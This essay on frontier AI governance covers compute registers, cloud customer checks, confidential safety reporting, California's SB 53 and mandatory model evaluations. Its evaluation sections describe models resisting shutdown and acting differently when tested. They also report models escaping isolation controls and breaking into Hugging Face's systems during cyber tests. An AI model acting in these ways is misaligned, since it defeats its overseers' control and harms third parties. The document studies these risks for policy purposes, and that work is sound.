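China's filing system began with rules announced in 2021. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers of algorithms that generate content or could influence public opinion had ten days after publication to file basic details and a self-assessment. The main purpose was to manage public opinion. From 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public had to pass a security assessment and register before deployment. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says that regulators then began withholding approval until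 they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". The piece argues against regulation in America, but it describes a real risk that officials can turn a register into a licensing system by declining to process complete forms.

The most extensive American scheme was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to report current and planned training of models using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' locations. Under the order, the Commerce Department also proposed a rule in early 2024 that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model above the 10^26 threshold.

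The order's legal basis was narrow. Heim, Fist and colleagues point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the powers over cloud customers applied only to foreigners and depended on a continuing national emergency. The powers over domestic developers came from a law on assessing the country's industrial base, and that law provided no clear way to check what companies reported. President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department finalized the cloud rule.

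### How a cloud company would check its customers

A know-your-customer duty requires cloud companies to identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing power. This could identify a developer that ignores a duty to register but still has to rent its computers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the idea from banking. Egan and Heim proposed it partly to close a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. Renting also gives a government more control than selling does, because the cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

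The scheme has seven steps:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim would have started at about the compute used for GPT-4.
2. The cloud company adds up each customer's use. It already bills by the chip-hour, and multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives the most operations the customer could have performed.
3. It looks for customers who are heading for the threshold. Most of them order thousands of chips in advance and negotiate with sales staff. For the rest, the company sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
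4. It establishes who the customer is. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the names, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its ultimate owners. The company checks these against official registries.
5. It asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. It then watches for use that does not fit the answer.
6. It reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, and an order much larger than current leading models need.
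7. It cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the check, and keeps a record of whom it accepted and refused.

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the warnings would come at 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Some warnings would be false, because developers run many experiments before and around the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that total compute can be two to four times what that run uses, so a customer can pass 10^26 without using that much compute to train any single model.

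Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud companies. "Securers" protect models from theft, although their ordinary defences would not stop a government's hackers. "Record keepers" store enough information for an investigator to trace a model to its developer after an accident. "Verifiers" check a customer's statements against what the chips did, and "enforcers" restrict or end a customer's access.

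Verification is the hardest of these tasks. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Cloud companies can see these patterns without reading the customer's code. In tests on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that real data centres would match this, since researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, and they think even a 5 percent error rate might lead to too many false reports. A cloud company also cannot tell which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, without looking inside the job. Special hardware may one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but in 2024 it was untested at this scale.

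These checks could expose an unregistered developer in two ways. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could require proof that a developer has notified the government before giving it access to chips for a run above the threshold. A developer without proof would have to notify the government or find another provider. Alternatively, cloud companies could report all their customers above the threshold to the regulator, which could compare the names with its register. Any customer missing from the register would have to explain what it was using the chips for. Both methods require a law that covers domestic customers, whom the 2023 order's cloud provisions did not cover.

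### A training run split among ten providers

Suppose a developer divides a training run of 10^26 operations, which is the threshold, evenly among three cloud providers. Each provider sees only about a third of the threshold, which is below the 50 percent level that triggers a warning.

Heim and colleagues partly address the risk that a developer will split a training run among providers to avoid detection. If the threshold sits just above today's largest models, the next generation will need about ten times as much compute. Hiding a run of 10^27 operations below a threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten providers, or more than twenty if each sets a warning at 50 percent of the threshold. Few companies can supply computing on that scale. This makes it hard to hide a run far above the threshold, but not one that only just exceeds it.

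How easily a provider could detect a training run split among ten providers depends on how the developer divides it. A run of 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 90 days. The developer could train for nine days with each provider in turn, moving a saved checkpoint from one to the next. Each provider would supply only a tenth of the total computing, but would do so on a very large cluster. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total, and a rule based on the rate would catch this version. The developer could instead use all ten providers at once, with a tenth of the chips at each, so that the rate at each looked modest. But the ten clusters would have to exchange data constantly over long distances, which slows training and appears in the providers' traffic records. Better methods for training across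 distant sites would make this version more practical.

Providers could address this by comparing customer lists. American competition law may restrict such comparisons, so Egan and Heim ask the authorities for guidance, noting that the authorities approved similar sharing of information about cyberattacks in 2014. A technique called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. A developer could still avoid detection by setting up a different shell company for each provider. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to disclose their real owners would help, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

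American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers began splitting large sums to avoid these reports, and Congress made this a crime. A similar offence for splitting training runs would let prosecutors act when a split was discovered later, even if no provider noticed it at the time.

### Private data centres and foreign providers

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their cloud companies. In these cases, the company checking a training run is either the developer itself or a partner that also profits from a fast run. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to internal use, but accept that a company has little reason to report itself. They suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

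For these developers, a duty to report hardware is more useful than a customer check. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles as well as capabilities, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The 2023 order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second was too high for this purpose, because a cluster just below it, running at a third of its top speed, could finish a 10^26-operation run in about five weeks. Belfield would add regular usage reports and audits. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work. Well-known companies are unlikely to escape a register altogether, so regulators need inspections to provide evidence of undeclared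 runs.

A developer can also rent from a provider abroad. American rules can bind American cloud companies in other countries, and Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that these companies owned most of the world's data centres large enough for a big training run. But strict rules in one country would encourage customers to move to providers elsewhere. They may also conflict with other countries' privacy laws. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a European customer to that customer's government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

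Access to chips offers stronger leverage. Belfield would allow exports of the most advanced chips only to countries that supervise frontier training, and Heim and colleagues discuss a similar "club". This could persuade countries that depend on American technology to supervise training too. It would have little effect on countries that make good enough chips themselves, and the leverage weakens as more countries learn to make them.

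### Privacy, trade secrets and unread files

Requiring cloud companies to monitor their customers seems to break the companies' promise of confidentiality. Egan and Heim reply that the scheme counts chip-hours and never looks at code or data. The customers are also few and mostly large companies, which have less protection under privacy law than individuals do. But the scheme does collect the home addresses and identity numbers of company owners, and foreign customers have reason to worry about who else might see them. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that cloud companies should often keep the records themselves and release them only in response to a legal demand or a suspected violation. This is better for privacy, but it rules out routinely comparing customer lists with the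 register, which is one of the best ways to find a developer nobody suspects.

A register could also leak trade secrets. Details of a model's design and training data would help competitors and might help a reckless group build something similar, so McKernon and colleagues would ask only for outlines and store them securely. A thief would gain little from New York's list of owners and contacts, but much more from a register detailed enough to forecast the next generation of models.

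Officials may also collect information and do nothing with it. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. McKernon and colleagues would leave out any item that has no clear use. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to employ their own analysts, who could also advise other departments. New York's charge on developers could fund such staff in its office. The danger is greater for cloud reports, which may include many false alarms, than for a register of several dozen models, which a few people could read in full.

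Microsoft is one of the companies that would have to check customers. It endorsed such checks in 2023, and its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls on governments to expand them. Providers would identify who obtains "frontier-scale compute" and who ultimately controls it, and watch for signs of evasion or serious misuse. The same checks would apply to customers with special access to a model's most dangerous capabilities. That would cover people a count of training compute misses because they misuse a finished model without training one.

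Microsoft also proposes a common international baseline, with shared triggers for closer checks, minimum standards for verifying owners, and protected channels for exchanging information. These measures would make it harder to split a training run among providers or move it abroad. They would also benefit Microsoft, because its smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. Heim and colleagues warn that such rules could concentrate the market further, and recommend that public bodies such as the US standards agency help provide free tools that smaller providers can use.

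## Reporting safety information to government

In safety reporting, a developer gives the government information about risks, such as whether its model could help someone make a virus. It does this at regular intervals or at set milestones, such as the end of testing, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Officials can't learn about these risks from New York's register of frontier developers, which contains owners, addresses and contacts.

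Under incident reporting, a developer whose model has never hurt anyone has nothing to report, but it may still have test results that a government ought to see. If it published them, competitors, spies and terrorists could read them too. Public documents therefore tend to leave out details of dangerous abilities and weak security, which a confidential report to government can include.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest design for such a system. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and the nine co-authors include two from DeepMind and two from GovAI. At the time, the main public collection of AI accidents, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harm from systems already in use. Kolt and colleagues wanted a reporting channel that would also cover near misses, newly found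 weaknesses and risks that developers expected but had not yet seen.

### Who receives what

Kolt and colleagues want reporting to achieve three goals. The first is awareness of risk, since preventing failures requires knowing how models fail. The second is better practice across the industry. A developer that learns of a new danger from a competitor's report can test its own models for it, and a developer that must show its results to outsiders gains less by skipping tests to release sooner. The third is regulatory visibility, which lets the government's specialists ask for further tests if, for example, a report describes a new biological capability.

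These goals partly conflict. Warning the whole industry requires sharing information widely, but companies won't want to describe their next training run if competitors can read the description. The proposal therefore sorts information into three classes.

| Class of information | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical details of its best models; the design, data, compute and methods of current and upcoming training runs; present and expected uses | Government only |
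| Risks and harms | Safety test results from before and after release; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards in the model; security, staff and customer screening, and internal review, including cases where these failed | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

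Some information belongs in two classes. For example, a better technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the product more useful, so a developer would not want to share it with competitors. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and offer examples instead of a precise definition.

Developers receive information only if they contribute it. This reciprocity gives a company a reason to join and stops it from benefiting from other companies' reports while keeping its own findings secret. The incentive is probably weakest for the developer with the most capable model, because it has the most to report and the least to learn from others. Reciprocity also has a drawback for the public. If one company discovers a way around the safeguards that most models share, a company outside the scheme does not get the warning, and its customers remain exposed.

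Independent experts from universities and civil society receive the same safety information as the participating developers. In return, they advise the government on what to ask for. They need expertise that officials lack, a habit of looking for ways to break things, and very good security of their own.

### What the government needs before it can use a report

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving these reports should have four qualities. It needs information security to keep secrets from hackers and foreign governments, and technical competence to understand the reports. It also needs governance capacity, meaning the money and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. Few agencies have all four, and the researchers expect that building them will take a lot of time and talent. One way to reduce this burden is to send cyber findings to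 a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency.

The proposal leaves the timing of reports open. A law could set a date, such as a number of days before release, or require a report when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. Dates are easier to enforce, but the reports can come far too late. If a developer reports quarterly and discovers a dangerous ability the day after filing, the government may not hear of it for almost three months, and by then the developer might already be using a successor.

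In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US House that would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). This is faster, but it requires a definition of "dangerous capability" precise enough for a developer to know when the seven days begin. The bill would leave that definition to the Commerce Department, in consultation with developers and other experts.

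### A biosecurity report, item by item

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a person without laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The biosecurity appendix to the proposal lists what the developer could report and to whom.

Only the government would receive a list of all the biology-related data in the training set, including scientific papers and experimental protocols. It would also learn which customers the developer had in mind, how well the model handled general scientific work like designing experiments, and how the developer had improved the model's particular biological skills, such as predicting how a pathogen interacts with its host.

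Other participating developers and the independent experts would see the finding about the virus and how the testers reached it, including the size and skills of the team, any extra training the testers gave the model, and the software tools they connected to it. The developer would add records of how people had used such abilities and a description of its safeguards. These might include leaving certain papers out of the training data or checking the identity of users who want help with new pathogens. A competitor could then run the same test on its own model without learning how the first model was built.

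The division protects trade secrets better than it protects the public. A list of biology papers mainly interests competitors, while evidence that a model can complete every step of making a controlled pathogen would interest a terrorist. Yet under the appendix, several companies and a group of outside experts would receive that evidence. This is hard to reconcile with Kolt and colleagues' suggestion elsewhere in the paper that a developer might show its most dangerous findings to only some of the participating government bodies. It would be safer to tell competitors which test the model had passed and how to run it, and to give the model's actual answers only to the biosecurity agency.

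The cybersecurity appendix is more convincing in how it divides information between the government and the other members of the scheme. Only the government would learn where the training data centres are and which known flaws exist in the developer's hardware and software, because an attacker could use this information and competitors don't need it. Reports of stolen weights would go to everyone in the scheme, because the thieves may try the same method on another company.

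### Obstacles and proposed remedies

The most obvious concern for companies is that reporting could expose trade secrets. Differential disclosure addresses this by giving different recipients different amounts of information. The government would receive more information about an incident than competitors, who would learn what hazardous use the developer had observed but not the model's design, data, compute or training method.

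Reporting a failure can also damage a company's reputation. Kolt and colleagues propose removing the developer's name from some reports before competitors and experts see them, while giving officials the full version. This protection is limited because there are few frontier developers, and the choice of tests alone may reveal which company ran them.

Legal liability is harder to deal with, because a developer that describes a weakness in writing creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. The proposed solution is a safe harbour, a legal promise that information reported in good faith will not be used to penalise the reporter, modelled on similar provisions in environmental and financial regulation. A narrow safe harbour would stop a court from using the report as evidence, which would remove most of the developer's reason to stay silent and still let victims prove their case by other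 means. A broad one would excuse the conduct that the report describes, so a developer could release a model it knew to be dangerous and escape liability by reporting the danger.

A company may also hesitate to report safety information that could damage it while its rivals report nothing. Developers could commit to the scheme together in advance, and each could pay a deposit that is returned in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith. For example, a company that deposited $40 million might recover $10 million after each of four years of proper reporting. This would help keep members in the scheme, but it would do little about companies that never join, because they pay no deposit and only a legal duty to report would bind them.

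Some developers will report inaccurately, by mistake or on purpose. Kolt and colleagues rely on legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and on independent auditors to help detect it. To keep reports out of the wrong hands, they recommend that developers send them under the same high security they are advised to use internally, and restrict who sees the most hazardous findings. Agencies that cannot protect or understand the reports need money and staff. With enough of both, they could also help developers that lack the resources to report properly.

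Differential disclosure, anonymity and deposits could begin under a voluntary agreement, while safe harbours, public funding and penalties require legislation. A voluntary scheme can therefore start sooner, but it depends on the honesty of the companies whose information the government most needs to check.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A company that must report its test results may run fewer tests, because a bad result can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from officials. Kolt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, but give no evidence of how common this reaction would be. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the same reasoning to argue against capability thresholds.

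The objection that reporting duties discourage testing is strong against a law that only requires developers to report the tests they choose to run. It is much weaker if the law also requires the tests, because then a missing result is itself a breach. A safe harbour helps too, by reducing the legal risk of reporting a bad result. Developers also have commercial reasons to find out what their models can do, since a company that sells a model to banks and hospitals needs to know something about its dangers.

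The developer can still do a required test badly. Testers who give a model too little time, or use a version that refuses most biological questions, will find fewer dangers and have less to report. The best protection is to make the developer describe its method along with the result. The biosecurity appendix includes questions about who the testers were and what extra training and tools the model had. If the agency employs an expert, that person can often tell from the answers whether the developer made a serious attempt.

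### Whistleblowers as a check on missing reports

Penalties and auditors work best when a developer's report contradicts other records. They are less useful when the developer has left out an unfavourable test, because outsiders may have no reason to suspect that the test took place, although the people who ran it know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn more than developers disclose. It also recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators. These protect people who test a model, whereas the safe harbour in the reporting scheme protects the developer.

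The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers. A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's reporting and transparency rules. The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who complained monthly updates, and share complaints each quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the complaint accuses.

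An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The higher standard matters because a company can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

The weak point is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees an alarming result is not covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a developer can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Amendments also removed protection for contractors, according to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. Contractors do much of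 the testing of new models, so the change excludes some of the people most likely to notice a missing result. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an article in the San Francisco Public Press, reports critics' complaints that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

Developers send their safety reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but covered employees cannot take complaints to that office under the new rules. The office would learn that an employee disputes a report only if the Attorney General, who may pass complaints on to other state agencies, forwarded the complaint.

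### What developers must send to California and the EU

SB 53 requires one regular confidential report. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

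Companies can use their most capable models for months before the public knows about them, so a report on internal use covers the period when outsiders know least. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Developers can be more candid when the assessments are confidential, although the final law requires only a summary. The requirement also does not cover frontier models below the law's compute threshold.

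The duty applies to "any assessment", so it can also discourage testing, because a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The law partly prevents this by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. But developers write their own frameworks, so they largely decide how thorough their assessments will be.

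For released models, the state gets less information than it would under Kolt and colleagues' scheme. A large developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new model, and may redact trade secrets and security details. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, but no clause requires it to send that version to the state, so officials start with the same document as the public.

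A developer that fails to file, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the duty. The California Assembly describes amendments that lowered the maximum from $10 million. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no safe harbour for true statements that reveal wrongdoing, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to keep the summaries short.

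Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the market. The report describes the model, the developer's tests and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also explains how the developer uses the model to build, oversee or test other models. Developers update these reports when the risks change significantly, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. This is much closer to what Kolt and colleagues propose than California's one regular filing is. However, the code does not require a report on a model that never goes on the market.

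### Compliance by late 2026

California has built the system for receiving reports. The Office of Emergency Services' web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal for internal-use summaries and incident reports. The page gives no figures on how many developers have filed or how often. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request.

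Legislators held a hearing on the law's results on 27 October 2026 and questioned company executives about cases of lost control over AI agents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the legislators promised a package of new bills. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), even the office of the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, found it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had to be reported.

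*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that transparency and private reports were not enough. The criticism is fair if the aim is to prevent a disaster, since SB 53 doesn't let California's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to act on an alarming summary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Even on that view, California has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The office also needs staff who can understand the reports, and one co-author of *Trust but Verify* has since joined it.

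In November the state's Government Operations Agency proposed a broader system. Its recommendations include wider incident reporting and more information about the use of AI to build new AI models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers mostly use AI this way internally, so the existing summaries should already describe the most serious risks.

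Outsiders may not find out whether developers send the internal-use summaries. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblower complaints. The California Legislature did not require either report to cover the summaries, or even to include the number of developers that had sent one.

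## Required evaluations before and after release

California's confidential summaries cover only the assessments a developer has made, so they can be no better than its testing. An evaluation requirement makes testing compulsory. Anyone drafting one must decide what the tests cover, when they take place, who runs them, what access the testers have, and what the developer must do in response to the results.

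| Choice | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests cover | A fixed list of dangerous abilities | Also how the model behaves and whether its safeguards hold |
| When they take place | Once, before release | During training, before internal use, before release and after major changes |
| Who runs them | The developer | The developer, independent testers and a government body |
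| What access the testers have | The same as customers | Versions that do not refuse, permission to retrain the model, and a view of its internal workings |
| What a result obliges the developer to do | Record it | Add safeguards, delay the release or withhold the model |

A developer could meet a narrow testing requirement by giving its finished chatbot a standard test, filing the score and releasing the model whatever the result. People who argue about "mandatory testing" may therefore have very different laws in mind. All of these laws require tests of a model, whereas an audit checks a company's conduct or claims.

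### Dangerous abilities and intended behaviour

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explains how tests could help prevent the worst outcomes, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind led the work, and the 21 authors included researchers from GovAI, CLTR, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do.

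A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause extreme harm. "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" lists nine relevant abilities: attacking computer systems, deceiving people, persuading people, devising political strategy, obtaining or building weapons, making long-term plans, building new AI systems, understanding its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Testers check whether it pursues goals nobody gave it, resists being shut down, or lets malicious users access its dangerous abilities.

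If a model refuses to break into a practice network, testers measuring capability learn almost nothing and need a version that will try. The refusal does give testers measuring alignment a result, but a weak one, because the model might respond differently if the request were reworded.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. Good behaviour in tests would not change this classification, but the developer would have to demonstrate it, along with strong controls on users, before releasing the model.

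Alignment is much harder to test than capabilities. A model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent a shutdown. Testers can try many situations, concentrate on the ones most likely to reveal a problem, and study how behaviour carries over from one setting to another, but they can't try everything. Lawmakers can reasonably demand fairly definite findings about some capabilities, but they should expect less certainty about alignment.

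### From test results to decisions

Shevlane and colleagues want results to inform four kinds of decision: about training, release, transparency and security.

Before training a new model, the developer tests its earlier models and some small experimental ones to forecast what the larger model will be able to do. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so the developer also tests the new model at intervals during training. If a result is worrying, the developer should delay or pause the run, look for the cause, and then change its methods or train a weaker model. The paper advises developers to have other useful work ready for the idle chips and to avoid promising customers a release date. Both steps make a pause less disruptive, so managers have less reason to resist one.

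Before release, the developer decides whether the model is safe enough and which safeguards it needs. It then widens access in stages as evidence accumulates, and can restrict or end access later. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest testing models before staff use them internally, since a model that helps AI researchers write code might insert subtle flaws. A law that requires tests only before public release would not cover this internal use.

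For transparency, developers would show their risk assessments to outsiders for criticism and report worrying results to regulators and other developers. This can backfire if a competitor learns that it has fallen behind and cuts its own testing to catch up. One solution in the paper is to report alignment problems promptly but withhold details about capabilities until after release, saying before then only that a model has passed some high threshold.

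If an evaluation gives a dangerous result, the developer also needs stronger security. It can limit the model's access to the internet and other software, monitor what the model does, and prepare to disconnect it quickly. These precautions protect against the model's own actions as well as thieves and dishonest employees.

The paper recommends delaying training when evaluation results are "sufficiently concerning" but does not specify how bad they must be, so a developer and a regulator may disagree about which results qualify. Risk thresholds and safety cases are attempts to settle this in advance.

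### Conditions for outside testers

Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace a developer's own tests, because its staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it. Outsiders can check the developer's claims and find problems that it missed or preferred not to look for. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a paper mostly by GovAI researchers, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) list six conditions for effective outside scrutiny, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

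The paper's list of what testers need goes well beyond what customers get. The table gives the main items.

| Access | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Automated queries, with the probabilities behind each answer | Run many trials and measure performance precisely |
| A version without safety training | See what users could do if they got around the safeguards |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Find the full range of the model's abilities |
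| Earlier and smaller versions | Forecast what later models will do |
| The network's internal activity | Study why the model behaves as it does |
| Training data, or a good description of it | Predict dangerous abilities and failures |
| The whole product, with its filters and tools | Judge how it will behave in real use |

Testers can run most of these evaluations by querying, or even fine-tuning, a model that stays on the developer's servers, which reduces the risk that its weights are stolen. But a developer that controls access can in effect veto any test it dislikes, so a law has to guarantee testers access as well as require the tests.

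Evaluators with a searching attitude try to find faults instead of working through a checklist. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only during regulators' tests, and a developer that knows a test in advance can similarly prepare a model for it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several teams test the same model and paying more to those that find flaws. Standards would specify which abilities to look for but not which methods to use. Testers who act in good faith would have legal protection.

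Proportionality means testing riskier models more thoroughly. A regulator can't know a model's abilities before testing, so it would first predict them from earlier models and then increase or reduce the testing as results came in. New designs would get more attention than small changes to familiar ones, as they do in aviation.

Testers are independent only if the developer gives up some control over who they are and how much they earn, which questions they ask and how, what access they have, and what happens to their findings. Auditors failed to expose continuing fraud at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, partly because they were not independent of the company's managers.

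Evaluations require time as well as money and computing. The ASPIRE paper recommended at least six months of outside testing before release, about as long as the evaluations of GPT-4 lasted. Requiring this for every model now looks impractical, because developers often release improved versions within months of each other. A law could require a long test for a new model and shorter ones for modest updates, which would follow the paper's principle of proportionality.

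The last condition, expertise, is hardest to meet in biosecurity. Very few people know how to judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and many of them work for governments.

OpenAI has recently moved towards these conditions. It wants outsiders to assess its safety cases and safeguards, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). For tests of the safeguards, it offers "grey box" access, which generally means more access than a customer has but less than full access. In November it announced a first phase of assessments by the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure workspace on its premises, a way to resolve disputes, and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

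OpenAI still decides a great deal under these arrangements. It wrote the priorities, and its principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and allow them to request redactions. Time for fixes is sensible, since publishing an unpatched weakness would help attackers. Redactions are more worrying, because a developer could use them to hide an embarrassing result. A regulator that received the unredacted version in confidence could check whether each redaction was justified.

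### Whether tests can find the danger

The argument for legally requiring evaluations has three premises: tests can find the danger, companies will test too little if left alone, and the results can guide decisions. If any of these is false, a mandate will cost a lot and achieve little.

Tests can clearly find some dangers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to target it. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the cyber risks fully, so the result is strong evidence of an ability but does not measure what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards in place. It also shows that a law requiring dangerous tests must require secure places to run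 them.

Failure is harder to interpret than success. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tester attacks a model 100 times and every attempt fails, the true success rate could still be about 3 percent. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Low rates matter because attackers can try many times. If the true rate is 1 percent, a test of 100 attempts has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing, but someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

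The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 100 attempts are ten tries at each of ten tasks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the tester has only ten observations, and the upper limit rises from 3 to 26 percent.

Testers can automate thousands of attempts at a hacking task, but laboratory trials with volunteers cannot be repeated on that scale. Shevlane and colleagues recommend tests with a wide range of difficulty, which help when testers can run only a few trials. If models complete none of the steps towards a dangerous result in one year and half of them in the next, testers have a warning before a model first completes the whole task.

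More attempts do not help if the testers are bad at elicitation, the skill of getting a model to perform well. Elicitation includes writing good prompts, supplying software tools and fine-tuning the model. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when they prompted it to reason step by step. A thousand earlier attempts without such a prompt would have given a precise but misleading estimate. A legal requirement should therefore specify how hard testers must try, for example by requiring at least the tools and skill that a serious attacker would have. Evaluators must be careful with the methods they discover, which may also help someone misuse a similar model.

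A released model can also keep improving after the tests, for example when other companies release models that it can use as assistants. Shevlane and colleagues propose testing significant updates before launch and repeating the whole process for large ones. They suggest measuring an update's size by the extra training, as a share of the original training, or by the gain on standard tests. The amount of training is easier to check, but the performance gain is a better measure of the danger, since a better tool may improve a model without any extra training. Testing after release is least useful for models with public weights, which the developer can't withdraw.

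Some models may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, and behave better during the test. More trials of the same kind would not correct this. Shevlane and colleagues cite this problem as one reason not to rely only on a model's behaviour, and hope that researchers will increasingly be able to check its internal workings. They also recommend keeping some tests private, since a model that has trained on the questions may pass without being safe. Until these methods are more reliable, a good result on an alignment test deserves less confidence than a result showing that a model has a particular capability.

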